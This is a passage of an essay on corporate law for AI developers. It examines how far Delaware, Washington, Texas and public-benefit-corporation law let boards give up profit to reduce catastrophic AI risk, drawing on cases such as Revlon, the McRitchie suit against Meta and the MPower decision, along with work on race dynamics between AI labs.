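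Elhauge also thought managers' discretion to sacrifice profit was worth having, because no set of laws prevents every harm. A sole owner whose factory pollutes a river faces pressure from the neighbours and from their own conscience, but the scattered shareholders of a listed company feel neither. A strict duty to maximise profit would force managers to act as if they felt no such pressure either. He thought competition, the threat of a takeover and legal limits on the size of the sacrifice would keep managers from going too far.

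Elhauge's account of how directors behave is convincing, but the legal right to sacrifice profit is harder to establish. As Bainbridge argues, a duty that judges don't enforce is still a duty, so their tolerance of a decision doesn't show that the law approves of it. Elhauge's best evidence is charity, which legislatures openly authorised, but Delaware judges tend to justify even charity as eventually good for shareholders. *eBay v. Newmark*, decided five years after his article, rejected his view of corporate purpose but confirmed most of the practical freedom he described. A director who asks a lawyer whether they may knowingly make shareholders poorer for the public's sake should therefore expect to hear that they may not, apart from modest gifts, but that courts seldom check.

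### Where the latitude runs out

Directors have the least freedom when they admit to having no business purpose. In a 2006 case about Disney's severance payment to its former president, the Delaware Supreme Court gave as an example of bad faith a director who intentionally acts for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests. An exculpation clause does not cover bad faith, so a director who gives away shareholders' money on principle may be less protected than one who is careless with it.

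Courts also stop deferring to directors who have a conflict of interest. Suppose an AI company's board pledges a share of future profits to a foundation that most of the directors help to run. Even if the pledge might do a great deal of good, the directors would probably have to prove that it was fair to the company. Directors can also be disloyal for reasons other than money. Chandler quoted an earlier Delaware opinion which warned that hatred, envy, revenge, shame or pride could lead a director astray as surely as greed. No one has added concern for humanity to that list, but a plaintiff's lawyer might argue that it belongs there.

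A board that sells control of a company for cash loses even the long-term business reason, because the shareholders will have no further stake in the company's reputation. If one buyer offers $100 billion for an AI developer and another with a much better safety record offers $90 billion, an ordinary board that wants to sell has to take the $100 billion, unless it doubts that the bidder can complete the deal. This duty, known as the Revlon duty, also applies to a reorganisation that would break up the company, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's guide *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026). A board has more freedom if it declines to sell, or if it merges with another company in exchange for stock and no single owner controls the combined company. Its shareholders then keep a stake in the future, so the board can again give long-term business reasons for its choices.

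Waste is the outermost limit on a board's discretion. Courts allow reasonable gifts, even though they resemble waste because the company gets nothing in return. A board that gave away most of the company's assets would find that very hard to defend, whatever its reason.

### One delay, two sets of minutes

Suppose an ordinary Delaware company has finished an AI model, and its own testers report that it can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply. No law forbids releasing the model, and holding it back for six months would cost the company about $2 billion in sales.

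The directors read the test results, question the safety team and ask outside lawyers what the company might owe if someone used the model to hurt people. The minutes record that an attack would bring lawsuits and frighten off business customers, and that the board believes a delay will protect the company's long-term value. Because the board is informed, has no conflict of interest and has a rational purpose, a shareholder's lawsuit would very probably fail before trial, even if the shareholder's expert thought the delay would save only a quarter of what it cost. If the directors believe the reasons they recorded, they are delaying out of commercial caution rather than to serve humanity.

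In a second version of this case, only the minutes are different. They record that the company has ample insurance, that its customers would not care, and that the directors expect shareholders to lose $2 billion and gain nothing. The board approves the delay solely because people outside the company might otherwise die. The shareholder can quote the minutes in the complaint as evidence of bad faith. Under the law as Delaware's judges state it, the directors have breached their duty of loyalty.

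The consequences for the directors are much less certain. A judge is unlikely to order the company to release the model, and the six months might well be over before a trial. The directors could in principle have to pay damages, since exculpation would not protect them, but the shareholder would have to prove how much the company had lost by not releasing a dangerous product. A sympathetic judge might also follow the Illinois court's example and supply the business reason that the board did not give.

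Moore's test requires a benefit to shareholders but not indifference to everyone else, so directors who sincerely want to benefit both shareholders and other people can record both reasons. Recording a commercial reason that nobody believed would be unwise, because emails and testimony can expose it. Chandler harshly criticized directors who had "cloaked" a grudge in the language of culture.

### The AI developers inside ordinary companies

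Several of the largest AI developers are ordinary corporations or belong to one. Meta and Microsoft build their own models, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI. Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations, so the four cases apply to them directly. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

The written law in other states can differ. More than thirty have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Pennsylvania passed the first in 1983, and many others followed during the takeover battles of that decade. Nevada's includes the interests of society. Indiana's goes further than most: directors need not treat any one group's interests as dominant, and the statute rejects the stricter review that Delaware's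 courts apply in takeover cases. In 1995, an Ohio appeals court declined to follow *Revlon*.

These statutes generally permit directors to consider other groups without requiring it, though Connecticut's was mandatory for years. They usually give employees and neighbours no right to sue. Lawyers disagree about how much the statutes permit. In 1990 a committee of the American Bar Association recommended reading them in line with Delaware's rule, so that directors could help other groups only where shareholders would also benefit. On a more literal reading, a board could lawfully record the second set of minutes. Courts have decided too few cases to settle the matter.

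Neither Delaware nor Washington has a constituency statute. Washington's corporate law requires Microsoft's directors to act in what they reasonably believe to be the best interests of the corporation, without specifying whose interests those are. That wording leaves more room for argument than *Trados* does, but it is a weak basis for deliberately sacrificing billions of dollars, and Washington judges may well look to Delaware for guidance. Washington also has a separate form, the social purpose corporation, for companies that want a broader mission, but Microsoft has not adopted it.

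Texas differs more from Delaware, whose statute has no comparably direct provision for ordinary companies. Under the Texas statute, nothing in the section on directors' duties prohibits a board from approving an action that promotes a social, charitable or environmental purpose, even if the company's charter names no such purpose. This does not amount to permission to give up profit, because it limits only that section and judges might find other duties elsewhere.

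A shareholder of a Texas company would also find it harder to sue. In 2025 the state wrote its business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and any others that opt in. To win, a shareholder must generally prove something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Ragazzo (2026), in *Texas's Attempt to Compete With Delaware*, concludes that the Texas legislature now favours managers more than Delaware's does, but that Texas courts have decided so few corporate cases that they offer little or no guidance on some important questions. SpaceX's directors may therefore have more freedom than Alphabet's or Meta's to hold back a model for humanity's sake, but they would have fewer precedents to rely on. The same protections would cover a board that rushed out a dangerous model.

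## Is preventing a catastrophe already in shareholders' interest?

Preventing a catastrophe is in shareholders' interest, but only up to a point. A disaster that destroyed an AI company, or the economy around it, would ruin the company's shareholders too. It is tempting to conclude that shareholder primacy never really conflicts with humanity's safety:

1. Shareholders are people, or funds that invest people's money.
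2. A large enough AI catastrophe would hurt those people along with everyone else.
3. Directors must serve shareholders' interests.
4. So directors who prevent such a catastrophe are doing their duty to shareholders, even if the company earns less.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the word "interests" in step 3 is ambiguous. It could mean the value of people's shares in this one company, the value of all their investments, or their whole well-being, including staying alive. The argument is most persuasive if it means well-being, but Delaware's courts take it to mean the value of shares in the one company.

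### How much risk would a shareholder accept?

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion. A new project would raise its value by 10% if all goes well, but carries a probability *p* of a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the company. If the board goes ahead, the company's expected value is (1 − *p*) × $110 billion. That is more than $100 billion whenever *p* is below 10/110, or 9.1%. In general, a project that would raise a company's value by a fraction *g* increases its expected value whenever

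*p* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

At a 5% risk of destroying everything, the expected value is $104.5 billion, so the project still makes shareholders $4.5 billion richer on average. The threshold is so high because the calculation counts only the value of the company. Shareholders can lose at most the $100 billion their shares are worth, however many other people the catastrophe harms.

An investor might instead own this company as part of a $10 trillion portfolio, worth 100 times as much as the company. The possible gain is still $10 billion, but the possible loss is now $10 trillion. The condition becomes *p* < *g* / (100 + *g*), and the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

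| Gain in the company's value if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk, counting only the company | Highest acceptable risk, counting a portfolio 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

For the project with a 10% gain, holding back is ordinary prudence if the risk is above 9.1%. Between 0.1% and 9.1%, holding back costs shareholders money on their shares in the company but leaves those who own a broad portfolio better off overall. Below 0.1%, going ahead is better for both the company's shares and a broad portfolio.

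These figures are simplified. Real disasters vary in severity, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. The portfolio threshold also depends on how the project affects other companies. If it made them more productive and raised the value of the rest of the portfolio by 1%, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If the company's whole gain came at the expense of rivals in the same portfolio, the investor would gain nothing and should accept no risk.

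Neither threshold accounts for lives lost or for harm to people who own no shares. An investor who thought only about money would accept almost a 0.1% chance of killing everyone to make a $10 trillion portfolio 0.1% larger. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

### The lawsuit on behalf of diversified investors

James McRitchie's suit against Meta's directors, filed in October 2022, depended on the difference between these two calculations. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (2022), his complaint relied on the traditional version of shareholder primacy. He argued that Meta's directors were failing its shareholders by making Meta richer at the expense of the shareholders' other investments.

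Much of his evidence came from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed. According to the complaint, Meta's own research linked Instagram use to mental health problems among teenagers, and the company chose not to act because it needed young users. In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its shares. When shareholders asked for reports on the harm the company might be doing, the board opposed the proposals and pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety.

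He also claimed that the directors had a conflict of interest because they owned so much Meta stock. The company required even its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 worth. If he was right, the directors would have had to prove that Meta's business model was entirely fair to diversified shareholders.

The directors replied that they ran Meta for the benefit of Meta's shareholders as such, and that Delaware law required this. Laster agreed. No Delaware court had ever said so outright, but he thought the principle was so basic that nobody had needed to, and he inferred it from how the courts had decided other cases:

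- Many of Revlon's noteholders had been shareholders only weeks before the sale, and some probably still were. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless refused to let the board protect their notes at the expense of the share price.
- In a 1996 case, a chief executive who owned 15% of a company lost his job there. The same court held that he could enforce his rights as an employee through his contract, but that the duties owed to him as a shareholder did not protect his job.
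- When Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity with Tesla stock, the courts asked whether the deal was fair to Tesla's shareholders. They did not ask whether those people also owned SolarCity.
- Delaware judges usually treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust the director. On McRitchie's theory it would be a reason for suspicion.

Laster explained the rule by writing that shareholders entrust the company with capital, not with "their hopes and dreams". Strictly speaking, directors manage the company for the benefit of its shares, and whoever owns them gets that benefit. This answers both the argument from well-being and McRitchie's argument about portfolios. Shareholders do want to survive, but that wish is not part of the investment that directors manage.

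The ruling still allows a board to consider catastrophe. Laster called it a caricature to say that directors must ignore harm to the economy. A company that does serious damage may become a pariah, and its directors can and should consider that when judging its long-term value. An ordinary board that fears a 10% chance of disaster can therefore act on that fear under the existing theory of its duties. It would need a new theory only if the risk were too small to outweigh the company's expected profit.

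Nobody can make a board look after diversified investors, but it is less clear whether a board may choose to. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary on the case argues that boards do this all the time. For example, they avoid buying unrelated businesses because shareholders with broad portfolios can spread their own risks and do not want each company to do it for them. The commentary concludes that the business judgment rule also protects a board that chooses to avoid harming outsiders. Boards do behave this way, but most of the commentary's examples are choices that a board can also defend as good for the company's share price. Laster also noted that if McRitchie had been right about the directors' duty, they might have been acting in bad faith by pursuing the wrong objective. Since McRitchie was wrong, the same logic could apply to directors who knowingly sacrificed their own company for the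 sake of everyone's portfolios.

### What a charter could change

Laster suggested three kinds of charter clause that could give McRitchie what he wanted. A company could limit its purpose to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, and a shareholder could then ask a court to declare other activities void. It could let directors use their powers only to benefit diversified investors. Or it could state that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors. These suggestions are as legally uncertain as Laster's other remarks about charters.

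The founders of a new AI company could adopt such a clause before they had any outside investors to persuade. Meta could not adopt one without Zuckerberg's votes. Even with the clause, directors would be protecting investments, so they could still accept a risk of just under 0.1% in the example above.

The clause might also harm the public. Laster cited a warning from two New York University law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. When one company expands its output, prices fall and its competitors suffer. Investors who own all of them might prefer less output and higher prices. Investors who own competing AI companies might likewise welcome a slower race because weaker competition would raise their profits, as a cartel would.

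Laster thought McRitchie's best point was that companies can profit by harming outsiders. But he doubted Delaware could fix this, because companies that disliked strict rules could incorporate in another state. He would leave the problem to regulators. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *The Emergence of Welfarist Corporate Governance*, expect investors to press companies harder to serve goals beyond the companies' own value. They doubt this will succeed economically, but hope it will make regulation politically easier.

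### What if companies served shareholders' consciences?

McRitchie wanted directors to consider shareholders' wealth beyond their stake in the company. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) argue that directors should consider what shareholders care about besides money. People already pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would give up $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage would not want a company they partly own to do the same.

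The economist Milton Friedman's classic reply, in 1970, was that companies should make money, which shareholders can then spend on good causes if they wish. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since a shareholder can donate as well as a company can, but not where the profit and the harm are inseparable. If Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings, its shareholders can spend their dividends on gun control, but Walmart might save more lives for less money by not selling the magazines. An AI catastrophe is an extreme case of the same problem, because shareholders could not reverse it with any amount of dividends.

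In their model, each shareholder puts a weight between 0 and 1 on harm to other people. Suppose a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. Society is better off with the clean option, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. The clean option costs $50 of profit and prevents $60 of harm, so a shareholder votes for it if their weight is above 50/60, or five-sixths. When the harm is much larger than the profit, a small weight is enough to make a shareholder vote to prevent it. Suppose a project would earn $10 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 billion, so a shareholder whose weight is above one-tenth would vote against it. People who own no shares count in this calculation only to the extent that shareholders care about them.

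Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on such questions, because the stock market tends to override their ethical preferences. Suppose the company in their example is clean and worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to sell for $110. Each small shareholder knows that their decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome, so even those who would have voted against pollution sell. The bidder then switches to the dirty option, worth $150. Nobody has a financial incentive to buy a dirty company for $150 and turn it into a clean one worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift", though they acknowledge that poison pills and changes in Delaware law have made such bids much harder.

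Hart and Zingales also admit that managers might disguise self-interest as ethics, and that if shareholders disagree enough about what is right, market value may be the best available compromise. In a later article, *The New Corporate Governance*, they note that some shareholders already press companies to take steps that may lower their market value.

Critics doubt that shareholders would use a vote well. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* argues that their social preferences are weak and contradictory, and that they often want less protection for outsiders than the law already provides. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) points out that most companies are private or have a controlling owner, so index funds have little influence over them. He also notes that the funds bear only a fraction of the cost of climate change. Both points apply to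 AI. A vote at Meta on whether to release a dangerous model would mainly reflect Zuckerberg's opinion, and people without shares would have no vote at any company.

As an account of current law, the proposal is hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling. Hart and Zingales think boards are wrong to believe they must maximise share value. They observe that a sole shareholder could tell the directors to earn less, and ask why it should be different when there are several. When there are several, some may want the money, and Delaware's rule protects them even if most of the others would willingly give it up.

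### Would a rival do it anyway?

So far we have assumed that the danger disappears when a company holds back, but in a competitive industry a rival may build the same system a few months later. The company's shareholders would then have given up the profit and still face the catastrophe. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for a company whose competitor has already chosen a dirty technology. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it if you didn't.

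If rivals will carry on regardless, a board should measure how much its own decision changes the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the company goes ahead and 9% if it holds back. The diversified investor's portfolio has an expected value of $9.01 trillion if the company goes ahead and $9.1 trillion if it holds back, so restraint still pays. It would pay even if it reduced the total risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. For someone who counts only the company's shares, going ahead is worth $99 billion and holding back $91 billion. The futility argument is therefore much more persuasive to a board that serves one company than to an investor who owns the whole market and would also own part of any rival that took the company's customers.

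Restraint by one company probably affects the others, but not by much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which each lab considers only its own share of a common danger. With five labs, each counts a fifth of the danger, which has the same effect as multiplying its private reward for speed by five. If one lab slows to the pace that is best for all of them together, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. In the model, racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. Making every lab spend a quarter of its effort on safety reduces this to 53.6%, while setting the best common pace for all of them reduces it to 4.1%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the gap between them helps explain why proposals for joint restraint attract so much interest.

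Rivals' reactions may also depend on who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a leader that slows down might make its rivals less reckless by setting an example and letting them catch up. But the leader might become reckless once it fell behind. A game cannot show how a real board would respond with billions of dollars at stake.

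*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, adds that competition makes safety research less useful, because learning that a system is dangerous achieves little if the developer feels unable to stop. But it leaves open whether a developer should race if it is certain that its opponent will. Developers rarely have that certainty, and every company in the race can use the others as an excuse to keep racing.

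The objection is weakest when the danger comes from one particular model. Holding back the model that could guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply protects people for six months if no rival will have anything similar before then. If a rival is going to release a similar model next week, the delay protects people for only a week and could still cost the company $2 billion in sales.

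## What does becoming a public benefit corporation change?

Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes the reasons a board may lawfully act on. An ordinary Delaware board has to justify generosity as a means to long-term shareholder value. A PBC's directors may give up some of that value for other people's sake and record that as their reason in the minutes. They must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders', but no rule requires them to give up a particular amount of profit, or any at all.

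Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. The idea came from B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies businesses as "B Corps", a private label separate from the legal form. William Clark, a Philadelphia lawyer who had drafted every benefit corporation bill introduced until then, explained the new form in a 2012 article with Babson. Delaware passed its own statute in 2013. According to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs are publicly traded or plan to be soon, and the form has become common in industries from banking to AI.

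### Three interests and no weights

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sections 361 to 368, a PBC is still a for-profit corporation and is subject to the rest of Delaware's corporate law. Its charter must state that it is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit.

The law defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects count. An AI company could name the safe development of AI, better software for schools or faster medical research as its benefit. The choice matters because a charter that names faster medical research gives the board an extra reason to release a risky model early.

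Section 365(a) contains the balancing requirement. The board must manage the company in a manner that balances three things:

- the shareholders' "pecuniary interests", meaning their money;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

A very powerful AI system might materially affect almost everyone, so its maker's directors can weigh humanity's safety even if the charter names a much narrower public benefit.

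The statute does not rank the three interests or set a minimum weight for any of them. The law professor David Yosifon, in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, argues that to "balance" them means to judge the relative importance of different values. He thinks it would be a mistake to treat directors as if they had to do mathematics, because "they are instructed to do ethics".

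Some arithmetic shows how much freedom this leaves the directors. Suppose the developer of the finished model from the earlier example, which could guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply, is a PBC whose charter names faster medical research as its public benefit. Holding the model back for six months would cost shareholders $2 billion. The directors value the harm this would prevent at $5 billion and the research it would delay at $1 billion. Two boards agree on all these figures but weight the three interests differently.

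| Interest | Effect of the delay | Board A's weight | Board B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money | −$2 billion | 60% | 20% |
| People affected | +$5 billion | 20% | 60% |
| Named public benefit | −$1 billion | 20% | 20% |
| **Weighted total** | | **−$0.4 billion** | **+$2.4 billion** |

Board A releases the model and Board B delays it. Both have balanced the three interests, and both have very probably complied with the law. If the named benefit keeps its 20% weight, the balance favors delay whenever the shareholders' weight is below about 54%. By the directors' own figures, delay would leave everyone combined $2 billion better off, yet Board A may still choose to release.

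Directors of a public benefit corporation could record in their minutes that they accepted a $2 billion loss solely to protect outsiders, as long as they had weighed the shareholders' loss. In an ordinary company, the same minutes would be evidence of disloyalty.

### The rescue of MPower Financing

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, according to the lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) dismissed the shareholders' suit, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, before trial, so the facts come mainly from their complaint.

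MPower Financing is a PBC that lends to international students at American universities. Its lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise money from new investors. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned 25.5% of its common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt. They offered $15 million. The day before the deadline they raised the offer to $20 million, but also asked for the right to swap their debt for shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. A financing round in 2021 had valued the shares at $15.50. After the swap the two funds would own nearly 85% of the company, and everyone else's combined stake would shrink from 74.5% to about 15%.

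The board gave the decision to a special committee of three directors who had no personal interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for an equally large financing that would dilute the other shareholders much less. MPower's chief executive and a lawyer for the company recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock demanded one in writing. But the committee approved the deal in March 2025 without one. The funds also gained the right to appoint a majority of the board.

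Shareholders with nearly 30% of the common stock sued the committee's members, mainly for not searching hard enough for a better deal. In an ordinary company, the shareholders could have invoked the Revlon duty, because both sides seem to have accepted that control was changing hands.

Cook separated two meanings of *Revlon* that earlier Delaware judges had often treated as one. If *Revlon* is a rule about what directors must do, it cannot apply to a PBC, because a board that must balance three interests cannot also be required to maximise the price for shareholders alone. The board of a PBC that develops AI may therefore sell the company for $90 billion to a buyer with a much better safety record, even if another bidder offers $100 billion.

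*Revlon* can also mean enhanced scrutiny, in which judges examine a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision. Cook thought this test might survive in a modified form, because selling control can still tempt directors and their advisers to be less than faithful. A judge would then ask whether the board's balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He left open whether this "PBC" enhanced scrutiny exists.

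He also cited a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander and other lawyers that suggests another approach. Judges might check closely whether a board got the most total value from a sale, but defer to the board on how to divide that value between shareholders and the public. They could then ask why the safer bidder had not paid $95 billion, without second-guessing the directors' preference for that bidder.

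Since Cook decided the case on other grounds, a later judge might treat his discussion of *Revlon* as dictum. But that judge would find it hard to reach a different answer on the price duty without ignoring section 365(a). The law firm memorandum Wachtell Lipton (2026) says that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests.

### Three conditions for protection

Cook dismissed the suit under section 365(b), the safe harbour. This provision treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Shareholders who sue must allege facts suggesting that the directors failed to meet one of these conditions.

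The statute does not define "informed", and Cook left open how strictly judges should check whether directors were informed when control of a PBC changes hands. Under the business judgment rule, directors fail only if they were grossly negligent, and MPower's shareholders conceded that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Enhanced scrutiny is stricter and requires directors' efforts to be reasonable. Cook thought the complaint failed even under enhanced scrutiny, because PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests and the shareholders challenged only the search for a better price. They had not alleged that the directors failed to learn about the other two interests.

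This reasoning is open to question. If directors must know about three interests, serious ignorance of any one should be enough to make them uninformed. Under Cook's approach, shareholders who believe a board sold their company too cheaply may also have to show that it neglected the public. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) warns that a complaint about price alone may not be enough.

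An AI company's directors would be safest legally if they had read the safety test results as well as the sales forecasts. They would also need to know what the company has committed to in its charter.

MPower's shareholders accepted that the committee's members were disinterested, but disinterestedness is a harder problem for directors who own stock. Suppose a PBC's director owns $50 million of its shares and expects the early release of a model to raise their price by 10%. The director stands to gain $5 million by putting sales ahead of safety. A large shareholding is usually a reason to trust a director of an ordinary company, but in a PBC it aligns the director only with the stockholders' financial interest, which is one of three interests the board must balance.

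Since 2020, under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would in an ordinary company. The director with $50 million of shares can therefore vote for the release and keep the safe harbour. A director who held preferred stock and favoured a deal that paid only preferred shareholders might lose the safe harbour, because judges would find a conflict in any company. The rule covers only conflicts that come from owning stock, so directors who pledged the company's profits to a foundation they ran could not rely on it.

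The rule makes practical sense because founders and executives usually own shares, and without it they might lose their protection whenever profit and the public interest conflicted. But it mostly helps directors who favour profit. Directors who own stock and vote to sacrifice profit are giving up their own money, so their shares are unlikely to prompt accusations of a conflict of interest.

The last condition is that the decision must not be waste. Cook applied the usual test, under which, for a decision to be waste, the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got money it badly needed, so its shareholders had no argument that the decision was waste. The test suits a bargain better than a sacrifice for the public, from which the company may deliberately get nothing back. Section 365(b) is worded in terms of what a sensible person would approve, and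 a sensible person might approve of a very expensive sacrifice that prevented a disaster, though Cook did not have to consider one.

Under the safe harbour in section 365(b), directors commit no breach at all, whereas an exculpation clause frees them from damages but leaves the breach in place. The shareholders' other claim, that the two funds had helped the committee to breach its duties, therefore failed as well.

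The shareholders argued that nothing in the record showed MPower's committee weighing the interests of students or anyone else. Cook rejected this argument because they had raised it only in a later brief, offered no specific facts and never used their right to request the company's internal records. He did not find that the committee had actually weighed those interests. Better-prepared shareholders might do better with this argument, although Cook thought this suit would almost certainly have failed on other grounds too.

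Drawing on the decision, the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe section 365(b) as in effect a business judgment rule written into statute, but they still recommend that the minutes show the board considering each of the three interests. Good minutes would prove that the board had this discussion, but not that the public gained anything from it.

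### Joining and leaving

Delaware at first made the form hard to adopt. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which created the form in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of each class of its shares to become a PBC. Shareholders who had not voted in favour could demand appraisal, in which the Court of Chancery set a fair value for their shares and the company had to pay it. Leaving the form required the approval of only two-thirds of each class, and the act gave dissenters no special right to be paid for their shares.

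By 2019 the vote required to become a PBC had fallen to two-thirds of the voting stock, according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2020) then lowered the requirement to a simple majority, both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. It also ended the special appraisal rights for shareholders whose company became a PBC.

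Appraisal could have been expensive. If a company worth $10 billion had become a PBC over the objections of shareholders with 9% of its stock, it might have had to pay them $900 million in cash. If only two-thirds of the stock had voted in favor, the payment could have reached $3.3 billion. A commentary on JD Supra suggests this risk may have deterred some companies from converting.

The same amendments further limited the damages that directors might owe for failing to balance. In 2013 a company could add a charter clause under which a disinterested director's failure to balance would not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation. Since 2020 this has been the rule for every PBC unless its charter provides otherwise.

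For an AI company, the vote to give up public benefit status may matter most. Investors who buy a majority of the voting shares can elect a new board, have it propose a return to ordinary status, and approve the change themselves. Yosifon asks how a board that still has to balance three interests could justify dropping two of them. He points out that only shareholders could sue to stop the change, and they stand to benefit from it. A company can guard against this in advance, because Delaware allows a charter to demand a larger vote than the majority required by statute.

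### Benefit corporations in other states

Between 30 and 40 states offer some version of the public benefit corporation, and many base theirs on model legislation drafted for B Lab. In *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (2025), the law professor Thomas Joo finds little in the model act that would restrain a company.

The model act gives every benefit corporation the purpose of creating "general public benefit" and lets it add specific benefits. Delaware requires a specific benefit. A bill in the Michigan Legislature (2011) gives the usual definition of general public benefit, which is a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole and measured against a third party's standard. An AI company under such a law could not limit its mission to making better software for schools. But Joo thinks the general purpose is so broad that almost anything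 could satisfy it, which makes it impossible to violate.

Directors under the model act "shall consider" the interests of workers, customers, communities and others, but they do not have to favour any of them, and the act expressly preserves the business judgment rule. Delaware's statute uses the word "balances", which seems to demand more, since directors can consider an interest and then give it no weight. In court the difference may be small, because Delaware's safe harbour is about as deferential as the business judgment rule.

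Minnesota's law is stricter. The 2016 version of the Minnesota Statutes' *Standard of Conduct for Directors* barred directors of a general benefit corporation from giving "regular, presumptive, or permanent priority" to shareholders' financial interests. Board A could probably have put shareholders first in one decision, but it would have had trouble defending a policy of always giving them 60% of the weight. The statute still did not require directors to put the public first.

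Joo uses Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, to illustrate the limits of the benefit corporation form. Patagonia became a California benefit corporation in 2012, and its charter lists a "just, equitable and supportive working environment" among its public benefits. In 2024 it gave 90 customer service workers three days to choose between moving to another city and leaving with severance pay. The workers could not sue over the charter's promise, and Joo doubts that a shareholder could have proved a violation. Patagonia's best-known act of generosity, a pledge of 1% of its revenue to environmental groups, dates from 1985, before the legal form existed.

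Joo concludes that the public benefit form is redundant, because courts do not enforce a duty to enrich shareholders in ordinary companies either. But he accepts that ordinary directors can lose in court if they admit to having abandoned that aim. Being able to admit it is a considerable benefit to a board considering a sacrifice of billions of dollars. The board would have to explain itself to its staff and investors, and perhaps to a regulator, and would struggle to keep up a commercial excuse that nobody believed.

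### More power for directors

Yosifon thinks that becoming a PBC mainly enlarges the power of the board, which already dominates an ordinary corporation. He thinks the many people who expect a PBC to be gentler than an ordinary company are mistaken. Ordinary directors choose only how to pursue shareholder value, while PBC directors also decide how much weight to give each of several goals. Fewer people can challenge them, because shareholders need a minimum stake to sue over how directors balance these goals, and the intended beneficiaries cannot sue at all.

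He gives the example of an AI company whose charter commits it partly to protecting the environment. Its board might decide that AI's eventual benefits to the environment justify devastating a local area now to generate electricity for training. An ordinary company's shareholders could at least delay or embarrass a board that rushed into such a plan. A PBC's board would be much freer to go ahead, and could sincerely say that it was serving its mission. A board could make a similar argument for racing to build a dangerous system, claiming that humanity will be safer if the most responsible company gets there first.

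The same freedom might explain why investors who care only about profit put money into PBCs. Yosifon theorizes that directors who worry less about lawsuits may make bolder and more profitable decisions, though he doubts that any director has consciously reasoned this way. His theory adds to the usual explanation, which is that a credible public mission attracts customers and good employees more cheaply.

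He also took the lack of any court decision on PBC directors' duties as evidence that those directors are secure. That evidence was weak, since most PBCs were young private companies whose investors had accepted the form. The MPower decision, which came after he wrote, is stronger support. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued over a deal that would leave them with a very small stake, and their suit failed at the first stage. But the committee in that case had hired independent advisers and looked for alternatives, and a careless board might not do so well.

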